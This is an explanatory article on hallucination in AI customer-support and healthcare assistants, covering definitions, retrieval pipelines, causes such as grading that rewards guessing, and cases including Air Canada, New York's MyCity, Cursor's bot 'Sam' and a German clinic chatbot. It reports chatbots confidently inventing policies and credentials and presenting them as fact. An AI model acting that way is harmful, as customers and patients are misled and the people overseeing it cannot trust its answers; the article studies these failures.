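# Hallucination in AI customer-support and healthcare assistants, and how vendors claim to prevent it

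## What are these assistants, and what counts as a hallucination?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that states as fact something false or unsupported by the material given to the system. The term applies mainly to large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from patterns in their training text. Companies use these models to answer customers, and hospitals and clinics use them to advise patients, look up treatments and write medical records. A false statement from a model can cost a customer money or add a disease to a patient's record that the patient does not have.

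### Five kinds of assistant

A customer-support agent is software that answers a company's customers, usually by chat or email, about matters such as deliveries and refunds. Its answers reach customers within seconds, and no employee sees them first. The company may still be liable for a wrong answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misstated a refund rule. Vendors often advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations they count as solved without a person's help. A conversation can count as solved when the customer believes a false answer and closes the chat, so the rate does not measure whether the answers were true.

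Patient-facing health chatbots answer questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. Some are general products such as ChatGPT, and others belong to a clinic or an insurer. The reader is usually a layperson, and again nobody checks the answer beforehand. In a poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF, 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). A June poll found that 29% do so at least monthly (KFF, 2026). In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that some people want a diagnosis without a doctor and others want to understand their lab results. Nearly all of them found the information helpful, though a false answer can also seem helpful if it is fluent.

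The other three kinds put a clinician between the software and the patient. Their use has grown quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 doctors in January and February, 81% were aware of AI in their practice or used it. That includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% had at least one AI application in their own work. By November, more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily in a survey by Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026).

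Tools that answer clinicians' questions summarise medical literature on request. No one checks the answer before the clinician reads it, and the clinician is the only safeguard between it and the patient. In the AMA survey, 39% of doctors used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. One such product, OpenEvidence, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a false answer.

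Drafting tools propose replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's online portal. A clinician is supposed to read each draft and correct or discard it as needed before replying to the patient. In the AMA survey, 19% of doctors used AI this way.

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor reviews, edits and approves the draft, which then enters the patient's record. Other clinicians may rely on the note without having heard the conversation. Doctors in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submitting it. The AMA found that 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, which is a somewhat wider category than scribes.

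Research on these health uses has lagged behind adoption. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only nine involved real clinical work. Most of the rest tested models on benchmarks or old records, and 17 used simulated workflows.

### A refund question, step by step

Support agents typically rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and the language model answers from them. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* is one vendor's account of how its agent, Fin, does this. The product's website lists five core steps: refine the query, retrieve, rerank, generate, and validate.

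A shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery and exchanges for 60. Its help centre still has an old page from when refunds were also allowed for 60 days. A customer writes that her boots arrived five weeks ago and are too small, and asks whether she can have her money back.

The software first screens the message for things it should not answer, such as attempts to obtain confidential data. It also looks for triggers the shop has set up, such as a complaint that starts a fixed procedure or a question that has a prewritten answer. Neither check finds anything in the message about the boots, so the software rewrites it as a question that is easier to search with, such as "refund for boots 35 days after delivery".

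The assistant then searches its store, which in Intercom's system can include help articles, PDFs, web pages and past conversations. Intercom's agent can also use customer data, which might include the delivery date. The search returns passages from the current returns page, the old one, the exchange rules, and an article on how long a refund takes to reach a bank account.

A ranking step, or reranker, then scores the passages and puts the most useful first. According to Fin's *How AI Agents Use NLP and RAG*, a well-built reranker also considers whether a document fits the customer's situation and moves outdated sources down, but many vendors skip reranking because it takes more computing than the first search. Reranking matters a great deal for the boots question because the two returns pages match it about equally well and differ in little except their dates.

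The software joins the best passages to the rewritten question and feeds everything to the language model, which writes the answer: the refund period ended after 30 days, but the customer can exchange the boots until day 60. (A model can also produce a sentence that the passages do not support, even with the right page in its input.)

The answer goes through an output check, which is any automatic test run after an answer is written and before it is sent. Intercom describes checks on whether the reply answers the question well enough and whether the company's own content supports it. Some systems use an LLM judge for these checks, which is a language model that grades or checks another model's output.

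If an answer passes, Fin sends it directly to the customer. If it falls below the system's certainty threshold, Fin sends a clarifying question instead. Fin can also abstain (decline to answer when the material does not support an answer) and escalate (pass the conversation to a person). Intercom says that Fin does both whenever a step fails its safety requirements.

### Hallucination or confabulation

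Researchers first used "hallucination" more narrowly than they do now. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In automatic summarising, it came to mean any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. The word then spread to output that is wrong about the world.

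The same answer can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher studying summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher testing general knowledge might not.

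Their remedy is to specify three things before counting hallucinations: what counts as true (a "reference world"), which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Every claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and an answer with at least one false claim contains a hallucination. For the boots, the reference world could be the contents of the help centre or the policy the shop really applies, and an answer might match the first and contradict the second. A claim that can't be settled from the reference world is unknown and does not count as a hallucination. That seems too lenient for a medical note, where an unsupported statement about a patient can do harm even if nobody can prove it false, which is a good reason to keep unsupported claims in the definition.

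Medical researchers don't agree on a definition either. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Sadat Alavi, 2026) found that they differ in whether they emphasize fabricated content, factual errors, faulty reasoning or false citations, which makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are.

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect details that a person produces without realising they are wrong, though they concede that fewer people know the word. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses "confabulation" in its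 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which notes some commenters' complaint that "hallucination" ascribes human characteristics to machines. The same complaint could apply to "confabulation", which also comes from the study of patients. Smith and colleagues admit this risk but argue that their term at least does not imply consciousness.

Defenders of the term "confabulation" disagree on how much it covers. NIST applies it to any false content that a system presents confidently, including output that departs from its input. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) tie it to filling gaps and exclude cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, calling such a model "simply misinformed". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary,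 meaning that they change with irrelevant details of the run. The paper's example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes named the correct mutant form of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also treat confabulation as one type of hallucination, in which a model gives an answer without enough knowledge to support it.

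"Confabulation" is more useful in its narrow sense, meaning a hallucination that fills a gap in the system's information with a plausible invention. Asking the same question several times may expose a confabulation because the answer can change, whereas a misconception from the training data can produce the same wrong answer each time.

de Boer and colleagues would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition, where the likeness to hearing voices is closer. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, and does so more often when there is silence or unclear speech. This bears on ambient scribes, because they turn speech into text as well as summarising it. An invention can get into the transcript before the drafting of the note begins.

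### Unfaithful answers, wrong sources and omissions

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, which diverge from the supplied material, from factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts. An assistant that works from documents or a recording can make either kind of error without the other.

The shop's agent is unfaithful to its source if it receives the current returns page but tells the customer that refunds run for 90 days. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies. Both errors contradict the source and are usually called intrinsic hallucinations. An extrinsic hallucination adds a claim that cannot be verified from the source, though it may happen to be true. In *A large language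 model for complex cardiology care*, doctors caught the system reporting an abnormality of the heart's left ventricle that the imaging reports did not mention. Staff in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reported that scribe output included medications, drug allergies and blood pressures that nobody had discussed.

An answer is grounded if the supplied documents or recording support every factual claim in it, but it can still be false. If the shop's old returns page ranks first, the agent will offer a refund until day 60, and a check like the one Intercom describes, which treats the company's content as the "source of truth", provides no basis for blocking it. Similarly, a patient might tell her doctor that she takes 50 mg of a drug when her prescription is for 25 mg. A scribe that writes down 50 mg has recorded the conversation faithfully, but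 the dose in the note is wrong. Such statements are hallucinations under the broad definition because they are false. A study that compares notes only with recordings will not count them, and checking against the same faulty source will not find them.

An omission is the absence of a relevant fact from an answer or note. Researchers count it separately from hallucination, because every sentence in the text may be true. The shop's agent makes an omission if it offers the exchange without saying that the boots must be unworn. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists a draft note from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physician rated its potential for harm at 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

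Relevance is a matter of judgement. Taylor and colleagues counted anything the physician would have put in a note written without the software. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of computer-written discharge instructions, counted only information that was in the reference text and necessary for safe care. An evaluator using the first rule will probably find more omissions in the same document.

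Taylor and colleagues also defined hallucination more narrowly than many others do. They used the word only for made-up information that never came up in the visit, and classed real information that the software had misplaced or misattributed as "accidental inclusion". One draft listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. That false statement about the patient is an accidental inclusion by their definitions but a hallucination by the broad one.

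### Rates and checks

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of sentences, answers, notes or conversations. The figure is meaningless without the unit. For example, if ten invented sentences appear in a set of 100 notes, each 40 sentences long, and no note has more than one, the rate is 10% per note but 0.25% per sentence.

Two more measures describe how well a check, by a person or a program, screens answers for errors. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the check flags, so a check that flags 80 of 100 answers containing a hallucination has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the same check passes 810 of 900 sound answers and wrongly flags the other 90, its specificity is 90%.

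## Why do they invent answers even when given the right documents?

A support agent can misstate a refund period even with the current returns page in its input. Some causes come from how developers train the language model, and these affect every kind of assistant. Others come from the steps around the model, such as the search that selects its documents or the speech recognition that produces a scribe's transcript.

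### Facts without a pattern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this stage would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true. A model can learn spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but it can't work out a birthday that wasn't in its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, which makes this a confabulation in the narrow sense.

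Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose that half the statements in a test are true ones from the training text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The proof then ties the model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

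The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell the right dates from the wrong ones misclassifies nearly half of the statements, so the formula puts its error rate close to 100%. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its output would then no longer resemble the training text, and δ would be large.

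For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many more probably don't appear at all. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

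The result applies to models that have only been pretrained, and it does not explain every invented answer. Models are notorious for making up references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in several places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

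A small shop's exchange rules and a clinic's opening hours are about as arbitrary as a birthday, so they are hard to infer from other facts, and they may appear on only one web page. This is the main reason for giving an assistant documents to answer from.

### Why guessing pays

After a model learns to predict text, post-training is meant to turn it into a useful assistant, and this removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess afterward because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores none. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers select data, methods and finished models partly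 by such scores.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.)

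Suppose the shop's agent is 60% sure that a pair of boots qualifies for a refund. On average, answering earns 0.6 points under ordinary grading and 0.2 points with a threshold of t = 0.5, but loses 0.6 points at t = 0.75. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, so a question about a drug dose needs a higher threshold than one about gift wrapping.

The 2026 paper includes an experiment on whether ordinary grading discourages caution. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. A second version of each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from about 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For all four models, a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the safer version lower. This is good evidence that common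 scoring works against caution, but weaker evidence that scoring made the models incautious in the first place.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may also encourage invented answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the resulting reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, a model will increasingly make up detailed answers.

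Adding documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues against comparing a model to a student who guesses in an exam, because the student can leave a question blank while the model can only compute the next piece of text. On this view, rewards can change the style of a model's writing but cannot give it the option of withholding an answer.

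Training can make a model more or less likely to say "I don't know," because that is also text it can generate. There is experimental evidence that models abstain when their confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when its instructions set no confidence threshold, kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. A shop might accept that threshold for a question about shoe care, but probably not for one about a refund.

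*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues, who name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, do not separate the two empirically. A model that gives a wrong date might lack any usable sign that it is unsure, or it might have one and answer anyway. Changing how models are graded would help more in the second case.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on 12 versions of four small open models, with discouraging results. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention,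 but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the reminder that they could abstain but hardly at all to the penalty for a mistake, even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct.

Moon worked alone and tested mainly small models, but the four larger models in the *Nature* paper declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. Moon's result is therefore stronger evidence against the remedy, at least for small models, than against the claim that ordinary grading rewards guessing.

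Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues count only false statements as hallucinations, while the proof counts any departure from the correct output, which would seem to include a refusal. The narrower definition matters more for a support agent, though a system that refuses nearly everything would be of little use.

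### From the search to the answer

*The search misses the right page.* In basic RAG, the software searches once and the model writes from whatever comes back. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that the model cannot pause to request what is missing, so a failed search can lead to a false answer. Questions that need two sources are especially prone to this. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) give the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". One document may name the server while another lists its specifications. A shop's assistant has the same problem if a customer asks about returning boots bought from the shop's outlet with a gift card, and the outlet and gift-card rules are on separate pages.

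Fetching many more passages may not fix the problem, because models often fail to use relevant information in the middle of a long input. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle".

**The passage is on topic but lacks the answer.** *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes the web's "404" error for missing pages was named after room 404 in a famous laboratory, and asks which laboratory it was. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. In a clinic, someone might ask whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the search might return a thorough article on its side effects in men.

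In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues tested how models answer questions when given documents. They called a set of passages sufficient if it contained enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. People labelled the passages for 115 difficult questions, judging them sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The researchers then classed each model's responses as correct, wrong or abstaining.

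| Model | Wrong with sufficient passages | Wrong with insufficient passages | Abstained with insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

The insufficient group has only 52 questions, so a single answer changes a figure by about two percentage points. That makes the table a poor basis for ranking the models, which all date from 2024. But every model gave some wrong answers even when the passages were sufficient, for instance because it failed to combine facts from different passages. Better search alone would not have prevented those errors.

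The researchers also ran larger tests on about 1,450 questions from three public collections. They labeled the passages using a language model that had agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Adding passages raised the share of correct answers but made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones, which is harder to excuse. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident, though they did not test this directly.

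*Documents conflict or are out of date.* If the search returns both the current returns page and the old one, the passages are insufficient by this definition because they contradict each other. If it returns only the old page, they count as sufficient, because the definition requires a plausible answer, not a true one, so a test for sufficiency can't detect a stale document. For example, one of the public collections includes a question about how many food allergens US labels must declare. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame was added. A supermarket's agent working from an older page would leave out sesame and still have a source to support its answer.

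A language model can answer from what it learned in training even when it is given the right document. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work in which models had to judge whether one statement followed from another. The models sometimes relied on whether the second statement was familiar from their training data instead of on the text supplied. A support assistant might make the same mistake and tell a customer that a shop's 17-day refund period is 30 days, because so many other shops allow 30. A healthcare assistant might give a clinician an old treatment threshold that changed after the model's training ended, even if the new guideline is in the input.

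It is hard to stop models from answering from memory because memory often helps. In Joren and colleagues' tests, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the passages they were given didn't contain enough information. Some of these answers came from memory and others from partial clues, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. A customer can't tell whether a correct answer came from memory, partial clues or a guess, and in none of these cases is it grounded in the documents.

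*The question contains a false premise.* A customer might write, "I'm still inside the 60-day refund window, so where do I print the label?" The most natural reply explains how to print the label. To answer well, the agent must notice that the window is 30 days and contradict the customer, which the raters' preference for agreement would discourage. The search may also miss the refund policy, since the question will mostly match pages about labels. Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions out of their tests, so their figures do not cover this failure. In medicine, the false premise might be a diagnosis the patient never received or a test that does not exist, and researchers have planted such details in questions to see whether models repeat them.

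*Long conversations can lead to errors.* Each new message usually goes to the model together with the earlier ones, so the input grows. Models use long inputs less reliably, according to Mishra and colleagues, and a fact from the start can lose its influence. For example, if a patient mentions early on that she is pregnant and asks ten messages later which painkiller to take, the model may overlook the pregnancy. Mistakes also accumulate. If the shop's agent wrongly accepts a 60-day window in its second reply, that reply becomes part of the input for the third, and the model may build on it as if it were true.

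### Silence and empty headings

An ambient scribe depends on a transcript, and often on a note template, normally without any help-centre page to misread. Either the transcript or the template can introduce invented details into the note.

Speech-recognition systems such as Whisper write transcripts one piece at a time, much as a language model does, using the audio as a guide. Silence and background noise provide little guidance, so the system may continue with text that only sounds plausible. In the best-known study, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, for instance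 because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that recordings with long pauses had more of them. Medical consultations have many pauses, such as when the doctor types or listens to the patient's chest.

Long recordings can be more likely to contain invented sentences. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found them in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." Another ended with a subtitler's credit, presumably learned from captioned video. Errors like the one about the wife are more dangerous in a medical record because they fit the conversation.

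Several groups have since tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech, where any text is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a 2025 experiment in which a newer version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version in another test. The gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of sounds. Neither figure is an estimate for medical consultations, which are mostly speech.

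Researchers can now reduce the problem considerably. Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with a modified version of Whisper. Other speech models have the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, four competing systems wrote text for 25–36% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own system. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether a scribe has the fault just from knowing whether it uses Whisper, because that also depends on the model's version and what the vendor has built around it.

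The second cause can produce errors even when the transcript is perfect. A typical note has fixed headings, such as history, physical examination, assessment and plan. If a patient calls by video about a rash and nobody listens to her lungs, the transcript contains nothing to put under "Lungs". In medical records, a normal finding most often follows that heading, so a model that must fill the space may write "clear". The note then records an examination that never took place. Audits of AI-written notes have found such invented examinations.

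In Moon's experiment, the small models abstained far more often once the instructions explicitly allowed it, which suggests why the template's design might matter. A template that allows "not examined" under each heading, or drops headings that the consultation did not cover, offers an equivalent choice. The experiment used short trivia questions, though, so a scribe may behave differently.

### What newer models have changed

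Newer models can avoid some of the errors older ones made. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues also write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

Their 2026 results show how much four leading models released in 2025 still guessed. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below were calculated by subtraction from the published SimpleQA scores.

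| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones, but it almost never abstained when it failed to answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained in about half of such cases. A ranking by correct answers alone would put Claude Opus 4.5 last and wouldn't show this difference in abstention.

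When the instructions explained that each error would lose the equivalent of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The models were still too poor at judging when not to answer for settings where an error does several times as much harm as a correct answer does good, as with many medical questions.

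SimpleQA supplies no documents, so these error rates don't apply to a support agent with a good help centre. They are more relevant when the agent's search finds nothing. Better search will make that rarer, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions can't be answered, however large the model or good its search.

Search methods have changed more than models' tendency to guess. In newer "agentic" systems, the model can break up a question, search several times and check whether it has enough information before it writes. This directly addresses the Project X problem, but it also adds steps where errors can occur. Mishra and colleagues warn that a false conclusion from an early step can influence later searches and spread through the rest of the process.

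## What have customer-support assistants invented, and who was held responsible?

A few false answers from support chatbots have led to court rulings, press investigations or a public apology. The best known came from Air Canada's chatbot.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, but that page said passengers could not claim the rate after travelling.

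Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed when to apply for it. Moffatt applied within a week, then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

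The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. This requires a customer to prove five things: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. Rivers found that the airline owed a duty of care because of its commercial relationship with Moffatt, that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

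Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known "separate legal entity" argument is his paraphrase. He answered that a chatbot is part of the company's website and the company is responsible for everything on it.

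He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, C$812.02 in all. (The damages look C$10 too low: the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36.)

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could protect a company. In a mailing-list discussion among law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low and Hedley, 2024), Hedley called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, and Low asked whether the terms would have held against a consumer. The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, in which case someone could have written the wrong rule into a script.

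### New York's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City released a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to tell business owners about city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, although a city law had forbidden this since 2020, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

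Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had earlier mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). Days after the first reports, the city had still chosen to leave the chatbot online, according to Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The city corrected some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to use its responses as "legal or professional advice".

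New York City's MyCity chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had removed it, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes the removal as an easy move for a mayor sceptical of his predecessor's technology projects. The chatbot was a small part of the MyCity programme. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on the whole programme and managed it poorly.

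### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, noticed that it logged them out when they switched between computers. When some asked the support team why, they got a reply signed "Sam" that called the log-outs "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

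Sam was a chatbot that had invented the policy. A customer posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Other users believed the policy was real, and some wrote that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He apologised, blamed an AI support bot for the incorrect response, and said the company was investigating a bug. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which summarises a report in The Register, Anysphere gave a refund and began to label replies written by AI. It traced the log-outs to a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first.

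This looks like a confabulation in the narrow sense. Customers wanted a reason for something the company had not yet explained, so its help pages presumably had no answer. The bot should have declined to answer or passed the question to someone who could find the bug.

### The specialists who weren't

In the same month, the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic company, invented qualifications for its managing directors, two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "aesthetic medicine", and it answered a third question with "aesthetic treatments". It ended each answer by offering an appointment. A German doctor needs recognised further training and an exam to use a specialist title (*Facharzt*). Neither man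 had one, and there is no specialist title in "aesthetic medicine" or "aesthetic treatments".

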